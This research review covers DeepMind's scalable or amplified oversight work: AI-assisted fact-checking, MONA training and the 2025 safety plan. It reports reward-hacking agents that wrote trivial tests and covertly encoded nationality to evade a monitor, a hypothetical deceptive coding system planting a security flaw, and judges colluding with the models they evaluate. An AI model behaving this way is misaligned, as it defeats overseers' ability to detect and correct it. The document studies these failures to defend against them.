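Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to check a sentence in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into factual claims.
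2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects word-for-word quotations from the search results.
4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim and gives a verdict on it.
5. It gives an overall verdict, which is "accurate" only if every claim is.

The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict served as the AI's confidence.

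The researchers recruited the raters through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were ready, Bridgers (2024) called this a "sandwich" setup because the AI is a better fact-checker than the raters but a worse one than the experts. The researchers can therefore use the experts' labels to check whether the AI's help works.

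### Splitting the cases by confidence

The first method divides the sentences between the AI and people working without help. In this experiment, 475 people rated the sentences. Their individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. Majority votes among the raters were right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%), still less often than the AI.

The AI did much worse when its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote. Using the raters' verdict on these sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

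The gain is small but statistically significant, and people need to rate only about 15% of the sentences. The measured gain may be slightly too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

The method also can't catch errors the AI is confident about. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in the 1,638 sentences that no person would check.

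### Giving the rater an assistant

In the second method, the rater sees some of the AI's work. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for the conditions with the most detailed results.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
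|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| The above, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No significant change | 84% | Significantly worse |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

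The 45% figure follows from the others in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but worse than chance when it was wrong. Because the AI was wrong on about two in five of these sentences, the losses canceled most of the gains.

Bridgers calls it overtrust when the AI is wrong and assisted raters do worse than they would have alone. Undertrust is when raters still make mistakes even though the AI is right. Every kind of assistance left some undertrust, but only the selected quotations helped raters when the AI was right without making them do worse when it was wrong.

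One likely explanation is that the AI can find a useful page but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only the quotation can still interpret it correctly. Also seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning would give the rater a reason to repeat the AI's mistake.

Raters overtrusted the assistant even though its display included a warning that its contents could be misleading. In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues offered to double raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Unassisted raters then did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without the offer), but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still overtrusted it.

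### When the raters improved

Jain and colleagues then combined the two methods. They collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations and used the majority vote for the 280 low-confidence sentences. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help.

However, the unassisted ratings came from the first experiment, while the assisted ones came later from a pool that included people who had already practiced the task. The researchers acknowledge that this practice may have contributed to the higher figure.

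A third round of experiments suggests that it did. Unassisted raters were now 74.1% accurate on the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%, and the quotations no longer helped significantly. Splitting the cases by confidence gave an overall accuracy of 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the quotations. Showing people everything, including the AI's confidence, now lowered their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences to 70.0%.

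Shah and Farquhar's 2026 summary overstates the benefit of AI-generated evidence when it says that such evidence "helps a lot", because the benefit disappeared once raters had practiced. Even in the earlier experiment, the quotations were significantly better than only two of the other eight kinds of assistance. The evidence for overtrust is firmer, because overtrust was large when the AI was wrong and continued when raters had a financial reason to be careful.

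### Consequences for critique and debate

In critique and debate, an AI system gives the judge reasons for a particular verdict. The fact-checking results show that such reasons can mislead people even if the AI isn't trying to deceive them. Training a system to win over its judge could make the problem worse, since it would reward persuasive explanations whether or not they are true.

Debate is supposed to prevent this overtrust by having an opponent challenge every false argument. In DeepMind's experiment, seeing opposing cases removed the overtrust but also the benefit of assistance. Raters did about as well as they would have alone, possibly because they ignored the assistance, which contained twice as much text as the next longest kind.

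This was a weak version of debate. Each side made its case once without answering the other, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for both verdicts. The result shows that presenting both sides isn't enough if the judge lacks the time or patience to compare them, but it doesn't show that trained debaters would fail.

One way to reduce the risk is to have critics and debaters point to facts the judge can check and leave the verdict to the judge. GopherCite's quotations served a similar purpose, though a model can cherry-pick them. Some tasks also have no evidence separate from the reasoning. To judge a mathematical proof, for example, a person has to see the reasoning itself.

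### Biases in human ratings

Shah and colleagues list other ways raters go wrong. People tend to favor longer answers and answers that agree with their own views, and the order of the answers can affect their choice. DeepMind's 2025 plan proposes two responses.

The first is to avoid situations in which people are biased. For example, a developer could compare only answers of similar length, or show each pair in both orders to different raters. This works when changing the presentation can remove the bias, but it is harder to find raters with no views on a political question.

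The second is to model how raters err and correct their ratings accordingly. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time. Under the formula from the 2017 preference experiments, that rate corresponds to a one-point difference in reward, so the developer could subtract a point from the longer answer's reward.

To make this correction, developers must know that the two answers are equally good. A longer answer may be better because it covers more, and subtracting a point would then penalize quality. Developers can measure the bias on easy questions with known answers, but raters may behave differently on questions too hard for them to judge, where the correction matters most.

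Recchia and colleagues, who were not part of DeepMind's team, studied confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. They told 192 participants that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, then had them discuss difficult questions with it. The model got 75% of these questions right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These arguments gave no overall advantage, but they improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong.

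In a second experiment, participants checked GPT-4's long answers by researching them online. Some also received the model's guidance on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. This limits what DeepMind's result can show about evidence, because people who expect an AI system to be right may find support for its mistakes when they look for evidence themselves.

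Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a more optimistic experiment from 2022, in which people talking with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well by answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else. That strategy stops working when the model knows everything the person does.

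### Tests beyond fact-checking

Jain also led two studies in 2026 that tested similar methods on a wider range of tasks. They are not independent checks on the earlier study, but their results were less encouraging.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered general knowledge, long documents and deception detection. Splitting the cases between people and GPT-5-mini by confidence scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. The model's confidence couldn't be used to identify these items, because it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

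Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions where its confidence was lowest, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But most of the gain came from accepting correct suggestions, and accuracy did not improve significantly on questions the model got wrong.

The researchers also had the model split questions into subtasks, and people answered the ones where the model had low confidence. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but did not improve accuracy at detecting deception. The subtasks may have focused people on what a conversation was about instead of whether the AI was being deceptive.

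*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI answers on 3,957 items related to AI safety, such as judging whether an agent's plan was dangerous. Three-person panels without help were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, but none of the tested rules for choosing between them came close. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers, the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better source alone.

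Assistance again seemed to make people repeat the AI's mistakes. When Claude was wrong, unassisted panels were right 36.7% of the time, while panels that saw its three most likely answers were right 20.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues had put the answers in random order and hidden the model's confidence to reduce deference to it. They caution that their comparison doesn't prove the assistance caused the drop.

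The study still gives a reason to keep people involved, because their errors overlapped less with Claude's or Gemini's than the two models' errors overlapped with each other. It didn't test showing raters only search results and quotations, the assistance that had worked best in DeepMind's experiment.

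## MONA: limiting what the AI optimizes instead of strengthening the overseer

Debate and rater assistance are meant to make the overseer's judgments more accurate. In January 2025, DeepMind researchers Farquhar, Varma and colleagues published *MONA*, which describes a training method that leaves the overseer unchanged and limits what an AI system can gain from the overseer's mistakes. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is myopic in that training ignores what an action earns later, but the overseer still considers the future by rating each action on how useful they expect it to be.

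Shah and Farquhar list MONA under amplified oversight because, like debate, it is meant to help weak overseers train strong AI systems. MONA is designed to keep the agent within the range of strategies people can already judge, whereas debate is meant to widen that range.

### Exploits that take several steps

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent needs at least two actions to get a high total reward, and no single one is enough. For example, an agent might interfere with a sensor and later do something the sensor would have caught.

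Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward, which works only if someone notices the hack. Multi-step hacks are harder to notice because an early action can make the evaluation of later ones unreliable. A long series of actions can also lead to situations that people don't understand at all.

### The two training objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a_i that maximizes

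r(s_i, a_i) + E[γ r(s_(i+1), a_(i+1)) + γ² r(s_(i+2), a_(i+2)) + … + γ^(T−i) r(s_T, a_T)].

Here s_i is the situation at step i, r is the reward, and T is the last step. E is the average over everything that might happen next. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An action therefore gets credit for all the reward that follows it.

MONA replaces this with

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i),

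where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer approves of actions that prepare for later ones. But what it learns about the future comes from the overseer's forecast instead of from what actually happened.

Suppose an AI system handles customer service. In step 1, it chooses which customers will receive a satisfaction survey and gets no immediate reward. In step 2, it handles their requests and receives the average survey score as its reward. The discount factor γ is 1. In step 1, the system could choose a random sample or use a complicated selection rule that happens to leave out most unhappy customers. The overseer doesn't notice this effect, but sees no point in the complicated rule and rates it slightly lower.

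| Choice in step 1 | Approval | Survey score in step 2 | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Complicated rule | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training reinforces the complicated rule because the inflated survey scores count toward the reward for choosing it. MONA reinforces the random sample, even though it uses the same ratings and the overseer never discovers the exploit. In step 2, the MONA agent still learns to earn good survey scores, but those scores don't affect how it chooses whom to survey.

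Feedback on every step isn't enough for this result. In the example, the overseer rates step 1 under both methods, but ordinary training still favors the exploit because it adds the later reward to that rating.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this point. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the immediate situation and the two rewards for its current action. One of those rewards is the overseer's approval, so the agent can still gain by making a bad action look good.

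### Tests on code and loan decisions

DeepMind compared the two methods on tasks designed to make multi-step reward hacking possible. The agent in the first two tasks was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, now-obsolete language model. Each task had two steps, and both methods received the same feedback.

In the coding task, the agent turned a written problem into ten test cases, then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't include checking whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of the agent's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

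After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Each method's results come from ten training runs.

In the loan task, the agent summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized references to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

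With ordinary training, the agent scored above 0.4 without setting off the monitor. It conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favorably for one nationality than for the other. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its reward fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect its reward.

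The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still only hinted at it. They suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The experiment shows that rewarding outcomes can produce hidden reasoning, but not that monitoring makes an agent hide it.

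### Tests in a gridworld

In the third task, an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole on a grid of 16 squares. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. By blocking the camera, the agent could push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. The researchers computed the approval from a policy that did the task as intended, and could add random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

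Using data that DeepMind released, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that a neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ended up exploiting the camera in 91.5% of cases and doing the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. DeepMind's researchers also used MONA to train an agent that already exploited the camera every time, and the agent stopped doing so. This suggests that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering an exploit.

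They also varied the optimization horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count toward an action. A longer horizon made the exploit more common. But when the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even when the noise was large, some horizon gave good results without the exploit. Longer horizons remained safe if blocking the camera took more boxes. Outside an experiment, a developer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest exploit takes.

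Another experiment, with two agents bidding against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. Under both ordinary training and MONA, the agents tried this but went back to competing, so there was no exploit for MONA to prevent.

Most methods of limiting optimization have not been tested in frontier AI systems, but Shah and colleagues describe MONA as a notable exception. However, MONA's tests with language models had only two steps, and the longer task was a small grid with an exploit the researchers already knew about.

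### Why the coding agent wrote better tests

In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) discussed the coding result with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, and asked why the method would discourage easy tests. If the overseer scores only correctness, an easy test gets the same score as a thorough one, so nothing in MONA's objective favors the thorough test.

Lindner answered that the scoring model probably also gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought this was probably the main reason MONA worked on this task, and said the team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He argued that the setup was realistic because a person who can't fully evaluate a set of tests would still find it strange to see the same test ten times.

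The comparison is still fair, since ordinary training used the same scores and produced the exploit anyway. But MONA does require the overseer to rate the exploit's first step at least slightly below an honest alternative, even if the overseer doesn't recognize the exploit. If the two ratings are equal, the outcome depends on what the model tends to do before training.

### Where the approval comes from

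MONA also stops working if the overseer's approval depends too much on real outcomes. In the survey example, an overseer who learned that the complicated rule led to high scores, but not why, might raise the rule's rating from 0.5 to 0.8, and MONA would then reinforce the rule. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe.

| Basis for the approval | Main drawback |
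|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rejects plans whose value the overseer can't see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | May forecast a high reward without revealing that it comes from an exploit |
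| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and sees the reward | The agent can steer the overseer into completing an exploit |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any exploit that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main language-model experiments used the second method. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the resulting reward as approval. The exploit returned, as the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the profitable decision.

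Filan raised a related objection that Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had published in 2020. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and the overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining the finished work. If the overseer foresees that the book will be a bestseller but not that it will be propaganda, their approval rewards the first step of a harmful plan. Lindner agreed that such a plan could score best even under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it.

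The danger is greatest when an overseer can predict a good result but not the bad method the agent will use to reach it. An overseer who also foresees the method will reject the first step, and one who foresees neither the method nor the result has no reason to approve it. Lindner thought it unlikely that a person thinking a plan through would foresee only the good result, though he agreed that a prediction market might. Filan suggested a more ordinary case, in which the agent hands the work to another program or a company, and the overseer can see the goal that program or company has been given but not how it will pursue that goal.

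### Exploits that MONA doesn't prevent

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into one step. A chatbot that flatters the user in a single reply earns its reward immediately. In the coding task, agents sometimes wrote programs that only listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage this. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with scalable oversight, which could make the judgment of each step more accurate.

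Developers therefore have to choose steps that are small enough for people to evaluate and too small for any single step to cause serious harm. Farquhar and colleagues concede that nobody knows how small the steps would need to be for a strongly superhuman system.

MONA also removes only the incentive to set up multi-step exploits, so an agent could still take the first step of one because that step looked good for some other reason, and then exploit the result. It could also pursue a goal it had acquired elsewhere in training.

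### The cost in performance

In 2018, Leike and colleagues expected myopic training to limit an agent's ingenuity. The approval term, r_A, is meant to recover some of that ingenuity. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r_A equals the later reward an expert would earn by taking over after the action, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as that expert. At each step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterward, and this action is at least as good as the one the expert would have chosen.

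The MONA paper also proves that MONA is optimal when approval is based on a perfect forecast of the best possible policy. But "optimal" here is measured by the reward as given. If that reward has a loophole, the best policy may use it, and a perfect forecast would teach the agent to do the same.

An AI trained with MONA misses good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of a move that MONA would have made difficult, if not impossible, to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, was less sure, because strong players took the move seriously once it was on the board. He thought some opening moves that AI systems discovered were better examples, because people understand them only after looking about ten moves ahead.

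DeepMind's experiments don't measure how much performance MONA loses by ruling out good strategies that people can't follow. The MONA agents got less measured reward on the coding and loan tasks, but the reward they gave up came from exploits, and the programs they wrote were better. Measuring the loss would require a task where such strategies exist. Filan proposed training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgment, to see how far it could surpass that player. Lindner liked the idea but said DeepMind probably shouldn't invest in it at that point.

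Lindner expected MONA agents to perform worse than agents trained ordinarily with a correct reward. But he still expected them to become clearly superhuman at some kinds of work, such as research, because he often recognizes good research proposals that he wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because the possible harm was still limited and better monitoring was a less demanding response.

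### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

The gridworld's overseer was unrealistic because its approval came from a policy that already did the task correctly. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced that overseer with two simple models trained on examples of the agent's behavior. One estimated the probability of intended behavior, the other estimated the probability of the exploit, and the difference between the two probabilities was the approval.

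In the best run with this learned approval, the agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, down from 99.9%. The drop may be weak evidence about learned approval itself, because Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's experiments, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely completes the task also has little opportunity to exploit it, so longer training could either improve its performance or bring the exploit back.

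## Amplified oversight in DeepMind's 2025 safety plan

By early 2025, DeepMind had published its work on debate and MONA as separate projects. In April, Shah and colleagues explained how this kind of research fits into a wider plan for making very capable AI systems safe. The plan is more than 100 pages long, and about seven of those pages cover amplified oversight.

The plan focuses on two ways AI could seriously harm humanity. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do damage. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm that its developers didn't intend. Amplified oversight is part of the work on misalignment.

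### A new name for scalable oversight

In July 2024, DeepMind's researchers still called the subject scalable oversight, a term used in the titles of their study of weak judges and Bridgers's talk on helping raters. A month later, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) called it amplified oversight in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of their team's recent work. They wanted to avoid suggesting that the work necessarily covers large numbers of situations, as monitoring does. They aimed to supervise any single situation well, even if the AI system was far more capable than people.

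The older name, scalable oversight, remained in use. The 2024 summary itself lists a scalable oversight subteam, and in December 2024 Bridgers, Jain and colleagues gave both names in a post about human raters. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a talk by DeepMind's Zachary Kenton as about scalable oversight.

In the 2024 summary, Shah and colleagues listed amplified oversight as one of the team's three "big bets" of the previous year and a half. The others were frontier safety, which includes testing whether models have dangerous capabilities, and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. They acknowledged that these bets didn't necessarily form a systematic way of dealing with the risks and that they were revising the team's overall approach. The new plan came out in spring 2025.

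### What an ideal overseer would know

In the plan, Shah and colleagues use a very broad definition of knowledge to decide whether an AI system causes harm knowingly. The definition is based on the reasons for an output. An intrinsic reason is one that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. If an AI system jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the reason for the harm is extrinsic, so Shah and colleagues class it as a mistake rather than misalignment.

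A reason counts as intrinsic if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the system's internal activity, to detect it, even if the system can't state the reason. Similarly, unconscious biases affect people's decisions even when people can't describe them.

Misalignment in this sense always has a reason inside the system that its designers wouldn't endorse. An overseer could therefore rule it out by meeting two conditions:

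- The overseer knows everything the AI knew when it produced an output.
- The overseer always endorses outputs correctly.

Shah and colleagues call this informed oversight. Suppose an AI system proposes a plan with harmful side effects, and the overseer asks what they are. If the AI answers honestly, the overseer learns about them. If the AI decides to hide them, that decision is part of its reasoning, so an overseer who knew everything the AI knew would find out anyway. But the overseer would still miss any harm that the AI didn't know about, as when a newly designed chemical compound is unexpectedly destructive.

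Amplified oversight lowers the goal to one input and one output at a time. A person should be able to give feedback on that pair that is as good as they could give if they:

1. understood every reason the AI system had for producing the output; and
2. could reflect on the right decision without limit.

The definition in the 2024 summary mentioned understanding but not reflection. Reflection matters because a person can know all the reasons for an AI system's output and still judge it badly. Suppose the system drafts a contract that lets a supplier raise its prices after a year, because this makes the supplier more likely to sign. A client who knows this reason still has to work out whether the deal is worth it, and could get that wrong if tired or in a hurry.

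Nobody can observe what a person would conclude after unlimited reflection, so researchers can't directly measure how close a method comes to this goal. DeepMind's experiments on debate and rater assistance used questions with known answers instead.

Shah and colleagues generally want people to stay involved in training, evaluation and monitoring, so that AI systems continue to respect human values. As people come to trust AI systems, those systems could imitate or take over some human judgments. They leave open what form the human role should take.

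### Planning for AI that outperforms its overseers

DeepMind's researchers see no fundamental obstacle that would stop AI at human level. They also assume that supervision gets harder as the gap in ability between a system and its overseer widens, especially if the system works at great speed and scale. They therefore want to use both AI and people to oversee sufficiently powerful systems.

DeepMind's 2025 safety plan considers it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030, so it favors safety methods that developers can quickly add to their existing training process. Debate fits this preference fairly well because it uses ordinary language models and a human or AI judge.

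Another assumption is approximate continuity, meaning that AI capabilities won't make large jumps if computing power and research effort increase gradually. If this holds, developers can test their oversight on each generation of models and correct wrong assumptions as they appear. They also don't need a method that works for arbitrarily capable systems. The plan's reference point is a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and the plan leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

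Shah and colleagues think that even if AI progress is continuous, AI systems that do research could speed it up so much that people would have very little time to react. Studies with hundreds of human raters would be hard to run in that time. The researchers expect that AI systems may then have to do more of the safety work themselves.

### From automatic checks to debate

The plan orders training methods by how hard the output is to judge. Each method addresses a problem that the previous one leaves unsolved.

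| Method | Source of the feedback | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Examples that already exist or that people can easily write | Many tasks have no such examples |
| Automatic checking | A program tests the output | No program can test whether a chatbot is helpful and honest |
| Human ratings | People compare outputs, as in RLHF | Some outputs are too hard for people to judge |
| Critique | People judge with the help of flaws that an AI points out | People may not know whether the critique is right |
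| Debate | People judge an argument between two AI systems | A dishonest debater may have tactics that an honest one can't counter |

On critique, Shah and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which raters found more bugs in code with a model's help. In the code experiments Leike described, however, such help didn't clearly improve people's verdicts.

In a debate, the judge sees only one of many possible exchanges, so a dishonest debater can change its answer to suit the objection. Suppose one debater, Bob, objects that a clause in a contract is too broad, and the other, Alice, replies that it covers only late payments. If Bob had called it too narrow, Alice would have said that it covers every breach. DeepMind calls this path-dependent lying. Cross-examination prevents it by letting Bob ask a copy of Alice that has no memory of his objection what the clause covers.

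Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which the plan lists as an open question. DeepMind published prover-estimator debate two months later.

Recursive reward modeling, which was the whole agenda in 2018, gets only a few sentences in the 2025 plan, next to iterated amplification. Shah and colleagues describe it as training agents to solve simpler subproblems and then using those agents to solve harder ones. They think the difficulty lies in choosing the subproblems. They don't mention that the helper agents in the original proposal assist only with evaluation. They also note that both methods have a lot in common with debate.

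### Why the plan favors debate

Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling all try to improve the feedback a model receives. Developers could instead accept flawed feedback and try to make the model learn the right thing from it. In weak-to-strong generalization, for example, a strong model trains on a weaker supervisor's judgments, and developers adjust the model's design or training so that it learns what the supervisor meant without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Shah and colleagues object that nobody understands generalization well enough to guarantee this result.

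A related idea is to look inside a model for information it has already learned. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, looks for a pattern of internal activity that gives opposite answers for a statement and its negation, as a record of the truth would. But a pattern that tracks what a character in a story believes might also pass this test, because a consistent character who accepts a statement rejects its negation. DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that arbitrary patterns can satisfy the method's requirements. In their experiments, the method found whichever pattern was most prominent in the data, and that pattern didn't track the truth.

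DeepMind therefore planned to work mostly on debate. The theory lets researchers study parts of the problem before superhuman systems exist, and language models have become good enough to test other parts in practice.

In April 2025, the theoretical case for debate was stronger than the experimental evidence. DeepMind's 2024 study hadn't found that debate clearly helped weak judges who could see everything the debaters saw. The plan also cites mostly negative results from an experiment in which language models debated computer code in front of people who couldn't program.

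Shah and colleagues distinguish debate from asking an AI system to explain its answer, because the explanation might be convincing but dishonest. Debate avoids this problem only if its rules make honesty the winning strategy.

Training models to debate is also harder than RLHF. The models have to argue over several turns, refute an opponent, and learn a game with an enormous range of strategies. Human judges reason well but have limited patience, while AI judges may need a lot of extra training. The task has to be too hard for ordinary human ratings to work, but easy enough for current models to debate usefully.

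For the next stage, the researchers proposed that human experts judge debates about difficult programming problems and factual claims. They thought success could affect how developers build advanced AI within a few years. They also imagined AI systems debating the best design for a carbon capture technology in front of scientists who might not have been able to develop it alone.

### Reasons without words and biased answers

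Most of these methods require an AI system to put its reasons into words. But a model may act on statistical patterns in a large dataset, or on a concept that has no short description in ordinary language. Similarly, a doctor who has seen thousands of patients may sense that someone is seriously ill without being able to say why.

These count as intrinsic reasons, so an ideal overseer would have to know them. Shah and colleagues write that amplified oversight should account for them, but their one paragraph on the problem proposes no method. Elsewhere in the plan, they suggest that an overseer could one day use interpretability to learn more about a model's reasoning and to check whether the model's explanations match it. They considered the research too immature for either use in 2025.

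Human bias is a problem even on simple questions. Amplified oversight reduces a hard question to easier ones that researchers hope people can answer, so its result depends on those answers. As in the 2023 theory of debate, a bias that most people share could determine that result.

Unlimited reflection is partly a response to human bias, because people would reject some of their biased judgments if they thought about them longer. Real raters don't have unlimited time. The plan suggests correcting their ratings for known biases, but new biases may become important as AI improves and rating gets harder.

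### What the plan leaves to robust training

The plan addresses specification gaming with amplified oversight and goal misgeneralization with robust training, which extends training to a wider range of situations.

The risk that most concerns Shah and colleagues, deceptive alignment, involves both. An AI system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people don't want, and deliberately takes power away from them to achieve it. In their example, developers reward a coding system based on how many of its changes they use. It learns to take shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it with more permissions and watch it less, it plants a security flaw that lets it install code without any review.

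According to the plan, deceptive alignment requires a flawed reward, a misgeneralized goal and the ability to plan. The researchers think models will very likely gain the ability to plan as they improve, and that flawed rewards are hard to avoid. They are least sure whether a model would acquire an unwanted long-term goal, which they rate anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

Amplified oversight changes which behavior training rewards. If a second AI system pointed out the shortcuts to reviewers, training would stop rewarding those shortcuts. However, according to the 2024 summary, even perfect amplified oversight might not be enough, because a model could still behave badly in situations unlike those it was trained on.

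Another reason for robust training is that debates take too much human time for developers to hold one about everything an AI system does, so they would rely on AI judges alone for most of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI judge reads a million outputs and sends the 1,000 it is least sure about to debate. If each debate takes an hour of human time, people spend 1,000 hours instead of a million. As in the fact-checking study, though, nobody would check the judge's confident mistakes.

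Because the judge might be misaligned too, Shah and colleagues suggest using the previous generation of AI, which developers have already aligned, to judge the next one. This again raises the question from 2018 of whether errors accumulate from one generation to the next.

The plan also considers a judge that secretly cooperates with the model it evaluates. The judge would have to overlook the model's bad behavior consistently, because reporting it even half the time would probably train the model to stop. Developers could test for this cooperation by inserting known failures and checking whether the judge reports them. The test works only if the judge can't tell the inserted examples from real ones.

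Developers can widen the range of training situations by searching for inputs on which the model behaves badly and training it to do better on them. The researchers don't know whether this eventually produces a reliable model or only fixes the kind of failure that is easiest to find. The same uncertainty affects safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A developer could argue that training rewarded only the intended behavior, but it is unclear how to show that training covered enough situations.

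If training fails anyway, the plan relies on system-level defenses, such as monitoring and restricted access, to limit the damage.

### Priorities in July 2026

In their July 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar write that the team is "fully in the midgame" and focuses more on putting its methods into production. Their three highlights are research on the reasoning that models write out, Google's framework for managing severe risks, and technical planning. Amplified oversight, one of the big bets of 2024, isn't among them. That may be partly because the team had published little of its recent debate work.

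Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought doesn't always show the real reasons for an answer, and other researchers had told the team that this made it effectively useless. Shah and Farquhar reply that the mismatch tends to occur on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the written steps. On tasks that require a lot of reasoning, including many of the most worrying ones, the model can't succeed without writing some of it down, so monitoring the text can be useful. The team is also preparing for models whose reasoning people can't monitor this way.

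A readable chain of thought gives an overseer some of the AI's reasons, which amplified oversight also tries to do. But developers use monitoring to look for bad behavior and amplified oversight to produce feedback for training. The 2025 plan warns against simply using a monitor's findings as a training signal, because the model could learn to hide bad behavior rather than stop it.

The team has also begun to work on the alignment of current Gemini models, under the name Deep Alignment. It had previously avoided such projects because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar give several reasons for the change:

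- Current models are probably similar enough to future ones that can greatly speed up AI research, so progress on aligning them may carry over.
- Choices developers make now may affect the alignment of later models.
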